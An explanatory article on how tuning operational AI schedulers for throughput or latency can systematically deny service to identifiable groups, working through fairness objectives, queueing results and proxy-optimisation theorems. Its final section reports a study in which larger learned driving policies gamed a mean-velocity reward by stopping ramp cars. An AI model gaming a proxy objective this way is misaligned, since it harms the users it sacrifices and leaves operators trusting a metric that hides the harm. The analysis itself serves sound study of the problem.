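# Proxy objectives in operational AI systems: how optimising throughput or latency can cut off groups of users

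## What operational AI systems optimise, and the worry about who loses service

An operational AI system is software that allocates or routes a live resource, such as bandwidth, computing time or electricity, with little human review of individual decisions. A navigation app that spreads drivers over a city's streets is one example. Operators tune these systems to quantities they can measure, such as how much data gets through or how quickly. The worry is that this tuning can leave a region or population without usable service even though nobody decided that it should. Here, "denial of service" means a loss of service caused by how the software allocates a resource, not the cyberattack of the same name.

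*Golden domes, fragile firms*, a March 2026 essay in The Space Review on the business risks of satellite constellations, raises a political version of this worry. In its scenario, a sudden escalation involving Iran leads governments, aid organisations and energy firms to seek more satellite bandwidth at once, while jamming and regulatory pressure shrink the supply. Routing software, rather than a minister or general, determines within milliseconds whose data moves and whose connections degrade. The essay argues that if the operator has tuned this software for throughput or latency, the software may preserve service for one set of users and effectively cut off another, with results that "look like political choices".

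This is a thought experiment. The commentator names no constellation that has behaved this way and offers no test or simulation. But the parts of the scenario are ordinary engineering and can be examined one at a time.

### What the software does and what it counts

The scenario centres on a scheduler, which chooses the next request or user to serve and how much of the resource to give them. According to APNIC Labs (2025), the research arm of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, a user between 56 degrees north and 56 degrees south has 30 to 50 satellites in view from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite broadband network, which assigns one of them to each user terminal for 15 seconds at a time. Starlink reported more than six million active customers in mid-2025. If each ran one terminal, the network would make about 24 million assignments a minute, too many for staff to review individually.

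Some schedulers follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Others follow a learned policy, which is a rule, found through training, for choosing an action based on the observed situation. A thermostat programmed to turn on the heating below 19 degrees follows a hand-written rule. If it instead learns through a winter of trial and error when to start the boiler so that the house is warm by seven, it follows a learned policy.

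Throughput is the amount of work or data a system completes per unit of time. Latency is the time from a request to its answer. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook for running large services, lists both among the measures that matter for user-facing systems, and warns against judging latency by its average. In its example, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% of requests take twenty times as long, or one second. The average can stay flat all day while those slow requests get slower. Engineers therefore also track tail latency, the time that only the slowest requests exceed, often the slowest 1%.

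Power margin is the power or stored energy left above what a system needs to keep running safely. The charge that a phone owner saves for the journey home is a power margin. A satellite with a small margin has to cut some of its work, which means dropping some users' traffic before others'.

Reinforcement learning is one common way to train a policy for such choices. In the standard formulation, which Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, set out, the software observes a state $s_t$ at each step $t$, takes an action $a_t$, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward $r$. Training searches for the policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

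$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. For a satellite beam, the state might include the length of each user's queue, the signal strengths and the battery charge. The action is the choice of which user gets the next slot, and the reward might be the number of megabits delivered in that slot. The training algorithm tries allocations, records the resulting rewards, and shifts the policy towards the choices that led to high rewards.

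The designers have to include everything they care about in the reward $r$. If the reward is the number of megabits delivered, a megabit sent to a clinic in a border province counts as much as one sent to a holiday flat, unless the designers weight them differently. There is also no penalty for leaving a user without service.

Designers choose such a narrow reward partly because they have no better one available. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold et al., 2019) reports that system or product owners often lack "a clear picture of what they want to optimize". It lists rewards that are poorly specified, or that must combine several goals, among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. Training also requires a reward for every action, far more than anyone could collect by interviewing users, whereas the system already counts traffic.

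Starlink collects latency readings from millions of routers every 15 seconds, and says that its routers in the United States alone take hundreds of billions of latency measurements a day. In a March 2024 note, Starlink said its staff had "rigorously tuned" the network's algorithms to favour lower-latency paths, "no matter how small the difference". It did not say in the note whether any of those algorithms are learned policies. It reported that its wider effort to reduce latency had cut the median at peak hours in the United States from 48.5 to 33 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile from over 150 to under 65. Tuning to a measured quantity can therefore serve users well, including those with the slowest connections. But neither figure accounts for terminals with no connection, because they have no round-trip time to measure.

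### Two meanings of "proxy"

Google acknowledges in the same chapter that "sometimes only a proxy is available". For example, operators may want to know how long the user waits but only be able to time the request at the server, and a slow web page can keep the user waiting long after the server has finished. The chapter advises starting with what users care about and working back to a measurement, because starting with what is easy to measure gives worse targets. A proxy objective is the measurable quantity that operators tune a system for, as a substitute for what they and its users want. The true objective is what the operators and the affected public want from the system, including whatever nobody measures.

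"Proxy" has a different meaning in discrimination law, where it is a trait that stands in for membership of a protected group, as a zip code may stand in for race. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, gives the example of a bank whose algorithm predicts repayment from zip codes and other information, without data on race. The bank still turns away Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately. Scholars and courts disagree about what makes the zip code a proxy in such a case: its statistical relation to race, the history of discrimination behind that relation, or somebody's intention to exclude.

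A proxy can be an objective that stands in for the real goal, such as a bank's prediction target, or a trait that stands in for a group, such as a zip code. A system can have a bad proxy objective without any trait standing in for a group. If a scheduler maximises megabits and thereby starves a random scatter of users, the objective is at fault, but no group has been singled out. The two meanings overlap when groups differ in how much of the scarce resource is needed to give one user one unit of service.

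Suppose a satellite beam covers two districts. A second of airtime delivers ten megabits to a user in the first district and four to a user in the second, where the terrain is worse and the terminals are older. As long as the first district has traffic waiting, every second moved there from the second adds six megabits to the total. A scheduler that maximises total throughput can make this shift using signal strength alone, without location or demographic data. Signal strength is a relevant input because it determines how much data gets through. But if the districts also differ in language, income or allegiance, signal strength correlates with those differences too, and the scheduler will allocate airtime along group lines even though its target mentions no group.

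Real networks also have places that are harder to serve. Starlink says that laser links between satellites are essential for reaching the most remote places on Earth, and that traffic sent over them can have extra latency. Tuning for low latency therefore affects a user far from any ground station differently from one beside it. This does not amount to denying anyone service, and operators can also spend money to make a place easier to serve. In 2025 Starlink planned to launch more than 400 satellites into polar orbits by the end of the year, enough to more than double capacity for its Alaskan customers. It said that the first of them had nearly doubled median peak-hour download speeds there within a month. But people made that investment decision over months, whereas a scheduler in a crisis has to work with the satellites already overhead.

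The general worry is older than the satellite scenario. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, put it into symbols for a well-meaning provider, one who wants to maximise both its own gain $U(\theta)$ and the benefit to the public, where $\theta$ stands for the system's settings. The provider does not know the true public benefit $B$ and works with an estimate $\hat{B}$. Call the settings it arrives at $\theta^{*}$, and the ones it would have chosen had it known $B$ itself $\theta^{\circ}$. The harm is the gap between them:

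$$\Delta B = B(\theta^{*}) - B(\theta^{\circ})$$

A negative $\Delta B$ means the public is worse off than it needed to be. The estimate can be wrong because the provider has misjudged some users' needs or left out people who are not users. The paper uses navigation apps as its example of harm that spreads beyond users, since heavy use can worsen congestion for every driver.

For one class of well-behaved utility functions, Kulynych and colleagues show that $\Delta B$ grows roughly with the square of the error in the estimate, so a small error produces a very small $\Delta B$. But economists commonly model public benefit as a sum over individuals, and a severe loss to a small group may barely change that sum. If a district has 1% of the users and they lose all their benefit, the total may drop by only about 1%.

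### The claim, taken apart

The scenario bundles together several assertions that need separate evidence. As a claim to be tested, it has three parts:

1. The policy denies service systematically.
2. The denial falls on an identifiable group.
3. No one intended it.

"Systematically" means that the same conditions would cut off the same users again. This excludes a storm that knocks out a ground station and a scheduler that drops requests at random when it is full. The service must also become unusable. Slower video for a mountain province is a grievance but not denial, and much of the argument over real cases will be about whether service was denied or only made worse.

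An identifiable group is one that an outsider could name without first looking at who lost service, such as the residents of a province or the customers of one telephone company. Without this condition the claim would be trivially true, because the people who lost service can always be called a group after the fact.

Intention is the hardest of the three to establish, and it can change over time. An operator may not have known in the first week that a policy was depriving a district of service. If the policy is still running in the tenth week, after the operator has received a complaint, the harm is harder to call unintended. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, cite reports of neglect and unresponsiveness among service providers, and doubt that providers can be relied on to have the incentive or the means to repair such harms.

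In 2026, by contrast, a real war with Iran led satellite companies to withhold imagery, and they announced that they were doing so. Planet Labs, which operates more than 200 satellites, first delayed new images of the Gulf states and adjacent conflict zones by four days. On 9 March it told customers that it would hold back all new imagery of Iran, the Persian Gulf and allied bases for 14 days so that adversaries could not use it for targeting, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026). A spokesperson said that no government had ordered the change and that "It is Planet's decision," as The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported. In April the company began withholding the imagery indefinitely, citing a request from the US government, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution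 of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet resumed supplying the imagery in July. By December, however, American firms were again limiting access at Washington's request, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), which cited the New York Times.

Here the denial was systematic and affected an identifiable group, the people who needed recent pictures of a named area, including journalists trying to verify strikes. Executives chose it, so it is a poor example of the effect in the scenario, but it does show how much people care about who chose. Within about a month the public explanation changed from the company's own judgement to a government's request, and at each stage people could question a spokesperson. If a routing policy had produced the same gap, the company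 could have said truthfully that nobody had decided anything, and customers in the region could have done little to check.

That uncertainty is a large part of why such an outcome matters politically. A government whose citizens lose their connections during a crisis can see only who lost service, and if the outage follows a border or a front line, it has good reason to suspect that someone chose to cut them off. The operator may be a foreign company with few competitors. *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (Brookings, 2026) says Starlink has about two-thirds of all active satellites and warns that nations could come to depend on foreign commercial platforms. The Space Review adds that governments treat the constellations as infrastructure while their owners must run them as products in a competitive market, so cutting off a contested region may please one regulator and anger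 another.

The harm from losing service also depends on whether users can get it elsewhere. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il describes as head of the US space commerce office, said when discussing the imagery limits that China could easily supply its own pictures of the same places. A village with one satellite terminal and no cable, however, has no other supplier.

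## Why maximising throughput or minimising latency can leave some users with nothing

The effect follows arithmetically from what the scheduler maximises, whether or not the scheduler uses machine learning. An example with two users is enough to derive it.

### Two users on one channel

Suppose a transmitter can send to only one user at a time. User A would receive 10 megabits per second (Mb/s) if the transmitter served A all the time. User B, who lives behind a hill, would receive 1 Mb/s on the same terms. Both always have data waiting. If $t$ is the fraction of time that goes to A, then A receives $10t$, B receives $1-t$, and the total is

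$$10t + (1-t) = 1 + 9t$$

Each second moved from B to A adds 9 megabits to the total, no matter how many have already moved. The total is therefore highest at $t=1$, where A gets 10 Mb/s and B gets nothing.

Destounis, Paschos and Gesbert (2018), in *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels*, draw the same picture for a mobile base station. They describe the alternatives with alpha-fairness, a family of objectives in which one number, alpha, sets how much weight badly served users get. The scheduler passes each user's throughput $x$ through the function

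$$g_\alpha(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \alpha \neq 1 \\ \log x & \alpha = 1 \end{cases}$$

and maximises the sum of the results over all users. At $\alpha = 0$ the function leaves $x$ as it is, which gives maximum total throughput again. At any higher value, an extra megabit counts for less the more its recipient already has. Its weight is $x^{-\alpha}$, so at $\alpha = 2$ a user with ten times another's throughput has a hundredth of the weight. Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia (2022), in *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, call alpha the "inequality aversion parameter".

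At $\alpha = 1$ the result is proportional fairness, which means that under any other allocation the users' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. On a shared radio channel everyone then gets equal time, as Bonald and Roberts (2018), in *Multi-resource fairness*, point out, but not equal megabits. As alpha grows without limit, the result approaches max-min fairness, where the scheduler cannot raise anyone's throughput without lowering that of someone who has the same or less. For A and B, the split of time works out as

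$$\frac{1-t}{t} = 10^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

| Objective | A (Mb/s) | B (Mb/s) | Total (Mb/s) | Price of fairness | Jain's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum total throughput ($\alpha = 0$) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Proportional fairness ($\alpha = 1$) | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 45% | 0.60 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.16 | 68% | 0.79 |
| Max-min fairness ($\alpha \to \infty$) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 82% | 1.00 |

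The price of fairness is the share of the maximum total throughput that the scheduler gives up. Under proportional fairness it is $(10-5.5)/10$, or 45%. It is this high because a megabit for B takes ten times as much airtime as a megabit for A. The measure weights all megabits equally, so B's first megabit, which might carry a call to a doctor, counts the same as A's tenth. If B's first megabit is worth more than that, the 45% figure overstates the loss.

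Jain's fairness index measures how equal the allocations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are:

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2}$$

The index equals 1 when everyone gets the same amount. If the scheduler serves $k$ of $n$ users equally and gives the rest nothing, the index equals $k/n$, which is why it is 0.50 when only A has service. This makes it easy to interpret, but it can stay high when a small group has no service. A network that cuts off 5% of its users and serves the rest equally scores 0.95. A network that gives half its users 10 Mb/s and the other half 5 Mb/s scores lower, at 0.90, even though everyone has service.

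A scheduler can include a fairness term and still, in practice, deny a user service. B gets nothing only at $\alpha = 0$, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ the formula gives B a billionth of A's airtime, and B receives about one bit every 17 minutes.

A base station can make this allocation one time slot at a time by serving the user with the highest value of $R/\bar{x}^{\alpha}$, where $R$ is the rate the user could receive at that moment and $\bar{x}$ is the user's average throughput so far. When $\alpha$ is above 0, a long wait brings B's $\bar{x}$ close to zero, which raises the ratio until B is served. At $\alpha = 0$ the denominator is always 1, so B's wait has no effect and the base station serves A in every slot. Destounis and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that 3G and 4G base stations use this rule with $\alpha$ close to 1. If so, ordinary mobile networks are closer to proportional fairness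 than to pure throughput maximisation.

Choosing proportional fairness lowers total throughput. In a simulation by Destounis and colleagues, ten users with good reception shared a base station under proportional fairness. Adding one user whose signal was 20 decibels weaker, a hundredth of the strength, brought total throughput almost 10% below the maximum, and adding ten such users brought it 40% below. The loss with one weak user is almost 10% because all eleven users get equal time, and the weak one adds almost nothing to the total during its eleventh.

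### Serving short jobs first

Minimising mean latency disadvantages users with long jobs because it puts them last. Suppose ten jobs are waiting for one server. Nine take one second each and one takes ten seconds. If the server does the short jobs first, they finish after 1 to 9 seconds, the long one finishes after 19, and the mean is 6.4 seconds. If it does the long job first, that job finishes after 10 seconds, the others finish after 11 to 19, and the mean is 14.5. Putting the short jobs first delays the long job by 9 seconds and saves each of the other nine 10 seconds. Whenever a longer job is directly ahead of a shorter one, swapping them lowers the mean, so sorting the queue from shortest to longest gives the lowest possible mean.

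The long job still finishes, because the queue runs out of short ones. Starvation, in which a user waits indefinitely because the scheduler always serves others first, requires new arrivals. When jobs keep arriving, the equivalent policy is shortest-remaining-processing-time (SRPT). The server always works on the job with the least work left, and interrupts it if a shorter one arrives. On a single server, this gives the lowest mean response time of any policy. But if a one-second job arrives every second, the ten-second job is never served. If one arrives every two seconds, the long job runs in the gaps and finishes after about 20 seconds.

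What matters to a job of size $x$, then, is how busy the smaller jobs keep the server. Call that fraction of the server's time $\rho(x)$. In the standard model of a single server with random arrivals, the job's expected wait before it first gets any service is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\rho(x))^2}$$

This factor is 4 when smaller jobs fill half of the server's time and 100 when they fill 90% of it. It grows without limit as $\rho(x)$ approaches 1.

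*Analysis of SRPT Scheduling* (Bansal and Harchol-Balter, 2001) reports that fear of this outcome long kept SRPT out of use. Engineers preferred processor sharing, in which the server divides its capacity equally among the jobs present. This gives jobs of every size the same expected slowdown, which is a job's response time divided by the time it would take alone on the server. *Classifying scheduling policies with respect to unfairness in an M/GI/1* (Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2003) also treats mean response time and fairness as goals that sometimes conflict.

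But when Bansal and Harchol-Balter compared the two policies, they found the unfairness of SRPT "surprisingly small". They emphasise heavy-tailed workloads, common in computing, in which a few huge jobs make up much of the total work. Under processor sharing, a huge job shares the server with all the other jobs, including other huge ones, until it finishes. Under SRPT, it waits for the small jobs, which add up to little work in such a workload, and then has the whole server. In *Scheduling*, a chapter of her textbook, Harchol-Balter (2013) proves an "All-Can-Win theorem", which states that if the server is busy less than half of the time, the expected time to finish any job, even the largest, is no longer under SRPT than under processor sharing.

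Simulations with real traffic gave similar results. Gong and Williamson, in *Quantifying the Properties of SRPT Scheduling*, replayed a million requests that the website of the 1998 football World Cup received over 14 minutes. They inserted test jobs of various sizes at random moments, about 3,000 times per size. With the server 95% to 99% busy, jobs of 2.5 to 4 megabytes did slightly worse under SRPT than under processor sharing, and at 10 megabytes the difference disappeared. The largest file requested in the real traffic was 2.9 megabytes, so very few real requests could have been in the size range that did worse. Schedulers often have only an estimate of a job's size, but in simulations in *Scheduling With Inexact Job Sizes* (2019), a shortest-first policy using estimates still gave lower average slowdowns than processor sharing in all 20 size classes.

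*PSBS* (2014), which proposes a scheduler of this type, says that starvation "appears rare in practical cases" but is still worrying. It describes job ageing, in which a waiting job gains priority over time, as a way to prevent starvation.

Most operational systems have many servers, and recent work shows benefits from serving some long jobs sooner in such systems. Strict SRPT tends to leave a few long jobs until last, when most of the servers stand idle. *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (Grosof and Hurtado-Lange, 2025) presents a policy that sometimes puts large jobs ahead of small ones to avoid this, and proves that it achieves a lower mean response time than SRPT at every load. *SPLIT* (Li, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, 2026) addresses tail latency under heavy-tailed workloads, where the slowest responses mostly belong to large jobs. Helping a large job on a single server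 delays the small jobs behind it, but with several servers the small jobs can keep using the others. The paper's policy reserves one server for the largest job waiting and runs SRPT on the rest. The paper proves that no policy does better on extremely long response times, provided the load stays below $(n-1)/n$ for $n$ servers, which is 90% for ten. An operator of several servers who tunes for the slowest requests therefore has a reason to serve long jobs that is absent when tuning for the mean on a single server.

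None of this helps once demand exceeds capacity. Dong and Ibrahim (2021), in *On the SRPT Scheduling Discipline in Many-Server Queues with Impatient Customers*, analyse a large overloaded system whose customers give up if they wait too long. They prove that under SRPT the customers split into two classes at a cut-off $\tau$. Everyone whose service takes less time than $\tau$ gets it immediately, and everyone whose service takes more eventually leaves without any. The cut-off lies where the customers below it exactly fill the system:

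$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[S \cdot \mathbf{1}(S \le \tau)\right] = s$$

Here $\lambda$ is the arrival rate, $S$ is the service time a customer needs, $\mathbf{1}(S \le \tau)$ is 1 if $S$ is at most the cut-off $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the number of servers. These results hold in the limit of a very large system, where no policy completes more customers per unit of time.

If demand is 40% above capacity and service times follow an exponential distribution, a common textbook assumption, the cut-off falls at about 2.5 times the average service time. SRPT serves 92% of customers and never serves the other 8%. First-come-first-served completes only 71%, but the 29% it loses are customers of every kind, and someone who fails today may succeed tomorrow. SRPT leaves far fewer customers without service, but they are always the ones who take longest to serve.

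### Requests that drop out of the average

Dong and Ibrahim also prove that the average wait of served customers falls to zero, while customers who leave unserved wait until their patience runs out. A dashboard that shows waiting times only for completed service would therefore show waits near zero, even if the system never served anyone who needed a long service time.

The same thing can happen with a handful of requests. Suppose a service receives 100 requests, 90 of which take 50 milliseconds and 10 of which take 800. The mean is 125 milliseconds. If the service refuses the ten slow requests and the operator counts only completed ones, the mean drops to 50, although no request has become faster. Google's advice to watch tail latency as well as the average does not help here, because the refused requests are missing from both. The 95th-percentile latency also drops, from 800 milliseconds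 to 50.

Counting refusals may not be enough either. If the service sends each refusal within 5 milliseconds and the log records it as an ordinary response, the mean is 45.5 milliseconds, lower than if the refusals were left out. Refusing a request lowers the mean whenever the time recorded for the refusal is shorter than the time the request would have taken. Recording every refusal as 500 milliseconds would protect a user whose requests take 300 milliseconds but not one whose requests take 800, so the recorded time has to match the slowest requests among the users the operator wants to keep.

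Mean wait can favour a policy that cuts some customers off, even when it includes the full wait of everyone who gave up. In the overloaded system above, suppose customers are willing to wait a minute on average and their patience also follows an exponential distribution. Dong and Ibrahim's formulas then give a mean wait across all customers of about 5 seconds under SRPT and 17 seconds under first-come-first-served. The 8% who never get service wait far longer than 5 seconds, but there are too few of them to raise the mean by much.

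### From costly users to excluded groups

In both the radio example and the overloaded queue, the users who lose out are those who need a lot of the resource. B needs a full second of airtime per megabit, while A needs a tenth of a second. If every user wants one unit of service and there is not enough of the resource for all, a system serves the most users by starting with those who need the least of it and continuing until it runs out. The remaining users get nothing. As with the two districts under one satellite beam, the procedure needs no location or demographic data.

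Suppose the cut-off excludes 10% of one group and 60% of another, so members of the second group are six times as likely to lose service. The system has no group variable, so deleting one can't fix the disparity. The pattern can also be hard to notice in a list of complaints. If the first group has 900 members and the second has 100, the cut-off excludes 90 people from the first and 60 from the second, so most people without service belong to the group with the lower exclusion rate.

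The relative difference between two groups' exclusion rates depends on how scarce the resource is. Suppose the amount needed to serve each user follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. Exclusion rates of 10% and 60% then mean that the group averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. If a little more capacity raises the cut-off by one standard deviation, the rates fall to about 1% and 23%. If capacity shrinks and the cut-off falls one standard deviation below its original level, they rise to 39% and 89%. The relative difference is therefore greatest when the shortage is mild. Few people lose service overall, but those in the second group are about twenty times as likely to lose it.

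Whether users who take a lot of resources to serve form a lasting group depends on why they need so much. Destounis and colleagues list users in basements and tunnels, users in remote areas, and users with faulty or substandard equipment. Someone passing through a tunnel will need the extra resources for only a minute, but someone who lives at the edge of coverage or cannot afford a better phone will still need them tomorrow.

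The paper's own proposal depends on this distinction. To recover some of the throughput lost to fairness, the base station temporarily blocks some users with weak signals but guarantees each subscriber service on, say, 95% of attempts. In a simulation with 100 subscribers, this raised total throughput by about 40% over the best fixed signal-strength cutoff that met the same guarantee. The gain fell to 10% with a 99% guarantee and to 2% with a 99.9% guarantee.

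The scheduler keeps a running count of all the users it admits rather than checking the guarantee for each person. The proof that each subscriber gets the promised 95% assumes that subscribers are statistically alike, each in good and bad spots as often as the others. In the simulation, a subscriber appears at a new random place in the cell each time. If five of the hundred always stayed at the edge of the cell, the scheduler could block them on every attempt and still admit 95% of users overall. The authors leave users with different spatial distributions to future work.

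Geography also weakens the reassuring results about SRPT. Those results concern jobs that are long because someone requested a large file, and that person's next request may be small. But SRPT ranks jobs by processing time, which can also depend on where the user is. On the radio channel above, a one-megabit message takes a tenth of a second to send to A and one second to send to B, so the message to B ranks equally with a ten-megabit message to A. In a district where every request takes ten times as long, residents get priority over users elsewhere only if their requests are very small.

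### When the effect disappears

Spare capacity removes most of this exclusion. If A wants only 4 Mb/s, the transmitter can deliver that in 40% of the time. A scheduler that maximises total throughput then gives the remaining 60% to B, who receives 0.6 Mb/s. Likewise, the overloaded queue cuts users off only because demand exceeds capacity. Dong and Ibrahim note that in large systems where customers can give up, waits are negligible under light or moderate load. A network can therefore run for years without excluding anyone, then start excluding users when demand jumps or capacity shrinks, with no change to its software.

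The incentive to exclude users also disappears when they all take the same resources to serve. If B could also receive 10 Mb/s, the total would be 10 Mb/s however the transmitter split its time, so neglecting B would neither raise nor lower it. B could still be left with nothing, for example if the scheduler settled every tie in favour of the lower account number and B's number was higher.

Individual users' losses can also average out over time. Suppose A and B swap places every hour, so that each could receive 10 Mb/s in one hour and 1 Mb/s in the next. A scheduler that maximises total throughput serves whichever user has the higher rate that hour, and each averages 5 Mb/s over the day. If it applied proportional fairness to each hour separately, each would average only 2.75 Mb/s. Si Salem and colleagues make the general point that fairness over a long horizon reduces total performance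 less than fairness at every moment. But a scheduler that maximises the total serves both users only if each sometimes has the higher rate. If A could still receive 4 Mb/s in its bad hour and B only 3 Mb/s in its good hour, the scheduler would never serve B.

Averaging over time also has limits when future conditions are unknown. Si Salem and colleagues prove that if conditions can change without restriction, no policy that learns them only after each decision can guarantee that it will match the long-run fairness of the best fixed allocation chosen in hindsight. Their own policy does match it when the disturbances are limited, for example when they are periodic. The length of the period still matters to users. If A and B take turns being connected every few milliseconds, neither will notice, but if they switch with the seasons, each goes months without a connection even though both are equally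 well served on average over the year.

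## What happens when a learned policy optimises a proxy harder: proofs and traffic simulations

The two-user example assumed a scheduler that finds the allocation with the highest total and stays there. A learned policy may fall short of that. Early in training, it might still give user B some airtime because it has not yet learned that each second given to B lowers the total by nine megabits. More training, a larger network or better sensors should bring the policy closer to the best possible score on its proxy objective. Whether that leaves people better or worse off depends on what the proxy leaves out.

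### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about incomplete objectives. They describe the world by $L$ numbers, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, one for each attribute people care about, where higher is better. The true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. The proxy utility $\tilde{U}$ rises with $J$ of them, where $J < L$, and ignores the rest. A state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, and $C$ rises with every attribute because more of any attribute uses scarce resources. Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$. A district's throughput, for example, cannot go below zero.

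A machine starts from some state and keeps changing it until the proxy is as high as it can go. If the world settles in a state $s^*$, then every omitted attribute $k$ has reached its floor:

$$s^*_k = b_k$$

The proof is short. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy had not yet reached its highest value.

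In this argument, an omitted attribute falls to its minimum even if maintaining it takes almost no resources, because maintaining it doesn't raise the proxy. For example, an objective built only from round-trip times doesn't measure whether a terminal has service at all. In the radio example, by contrast, B lost out because serving B took more airtime.

The theorem assumes, however, that the proxy keeps rising as the counted attributes rise, so this argument also fails when there is spare capacity. It also assumes that the machine can trade any attribute for any other, which isn't true of coverage when a satellite that passes over a rich coast also passes over the poor hinterland. Finally, it assumes that the proxy stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to an operator who changes the proxy after the first complaints.

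Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 1 for each of those and 7 for each of the others, so true utility is 16. As the machine shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, true utility rises to 20, when all four values are 5, and then falls. At the end, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are zero, and true utility is 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so someone watching only the proxy would have no reason to stop when true utility peaks.

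### Whether hitting the floor does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reaching the floor is not always bad. If the site had started with a total of 12, it would have ended up better off. They therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which true utility ends below any chosen level. The possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, roughly one that does not extend forever in any direction, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

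Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors may be high enough to prevent the damage. In Neth's example, the world has two attributes, happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy leads to a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that starts with 3 of each attribute but a gain for one that starts with 2 of each, although compactness holds in both. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Bandwidth clearly illustrates the first problem, since a user can't receive less than zero.

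Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in the best possible state. Maximising the proxy then misses that state. Actual Balance, which is stricter, holds if an omitted attribute is above its floor today and its fall to the floor would leave the world worse off than today, whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

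An attribute in this model can be one person's well-being, so the conditions apply directly to users A and B. Suppose they start with equal airtime and the proxy counts only A's throughput. Whether either condition holds depends on how the benefit to each of them adds up:

| How benefit adds up | Equal airtime | B cut off | Best possible split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of megabits | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
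| Sum of square roots of megabits | 2.943 | 3.162 | 3.317 |
| Sum of logarithms of megabits | 0.916 | falls without limit | 0.916 |

If only the sum of megabits matters, neither Minimal Balance nor Actual Balance holds, and the scheduler does best by cutting B off. With square roots, Minimal Balance holds and Actual Balance fails. The best split gives B a little airtime, but cutting B off still beats the starting state. With logarithms, both conditions hold. Neth calls the gap between the best state and the proxy's result the ideal proxy loss, and the gap between the starting state and the proxy's result the actual proxy loss. In the square-root case, the ideal loss is about 0.15 and the actual loss is negative.

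So the mathematics alone can't show that cutting off a user is harmful. That also requires a judgement about how much weight to give a badly served person's loss, and an operator who values every megabit equally can accept the theorem without changing anything. Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the present state of the world is usually at least somewhat well-rounded, for reasons nobody has fully measured. This seems a safe assumption for a district that has service today and relies on it for emergency calls, but it is less obviously true of a district whose residents mostly use another network.

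Neth also points out that the results concern only the long run. They give no rate, so an operator can't use them to work out whether a policy will get close to the harmful end point after a week of training or a century. Finding that out requires training policies and observing what they do.

### The car that stops on the ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies this in simulated systems, including a motorway where cars from a ramp merge into the main stream. A learned policy drove some of the cars. The rest followed a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The policy set the acceleration of each car it controlled, based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

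The researchers wanted short commutes without much acceleration. In a faulty version of this objective, they replaced commute time with mean velocity, which sounds like the same goal. Policies with small neural networks let their cars merge, which slowed the main stream a little. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and kept them there. Mean velocity rose even though the cars on the ramp were stationary, because the many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down.

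Invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose 55 cars all travel at 20 metres per second (m/s) while merging. If five of them stop on the ramp, the other 50 can do 25 m/s. The mean is then

$$\frac{50 \times 25 + 5 \times 0}{55} \approx 22.7 \text{ m/s}$$

which is higher than 20. Stopping the ramp cars raises the mean only if there are few of them. With the same 50 cars on the main road, it pays to hold back 12 ramp cars but not 13. A proxy of this kind therefore favours sacrificing a small group, because a small group's losses are the easiest to outweigh.

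Commute time behaves differently because it is distance divided by speed. Over two kilometres, speeding up from 20 to 25 m/s shortens a driver's trip by 20 seconds, while slowing from 20 m/s to zero lengthens it without limit. For trips of equal length, minimising total travel time is the same as alpha-fairness at $\alpha = 2$, with speed in place of throughput, and maximising mean velocity is the case $\alpha = 0$. When the researchers replaced commute time with mean velocity, they removed all the extra weight on the slowest cars, though neither metric includes an explicit fairness term.

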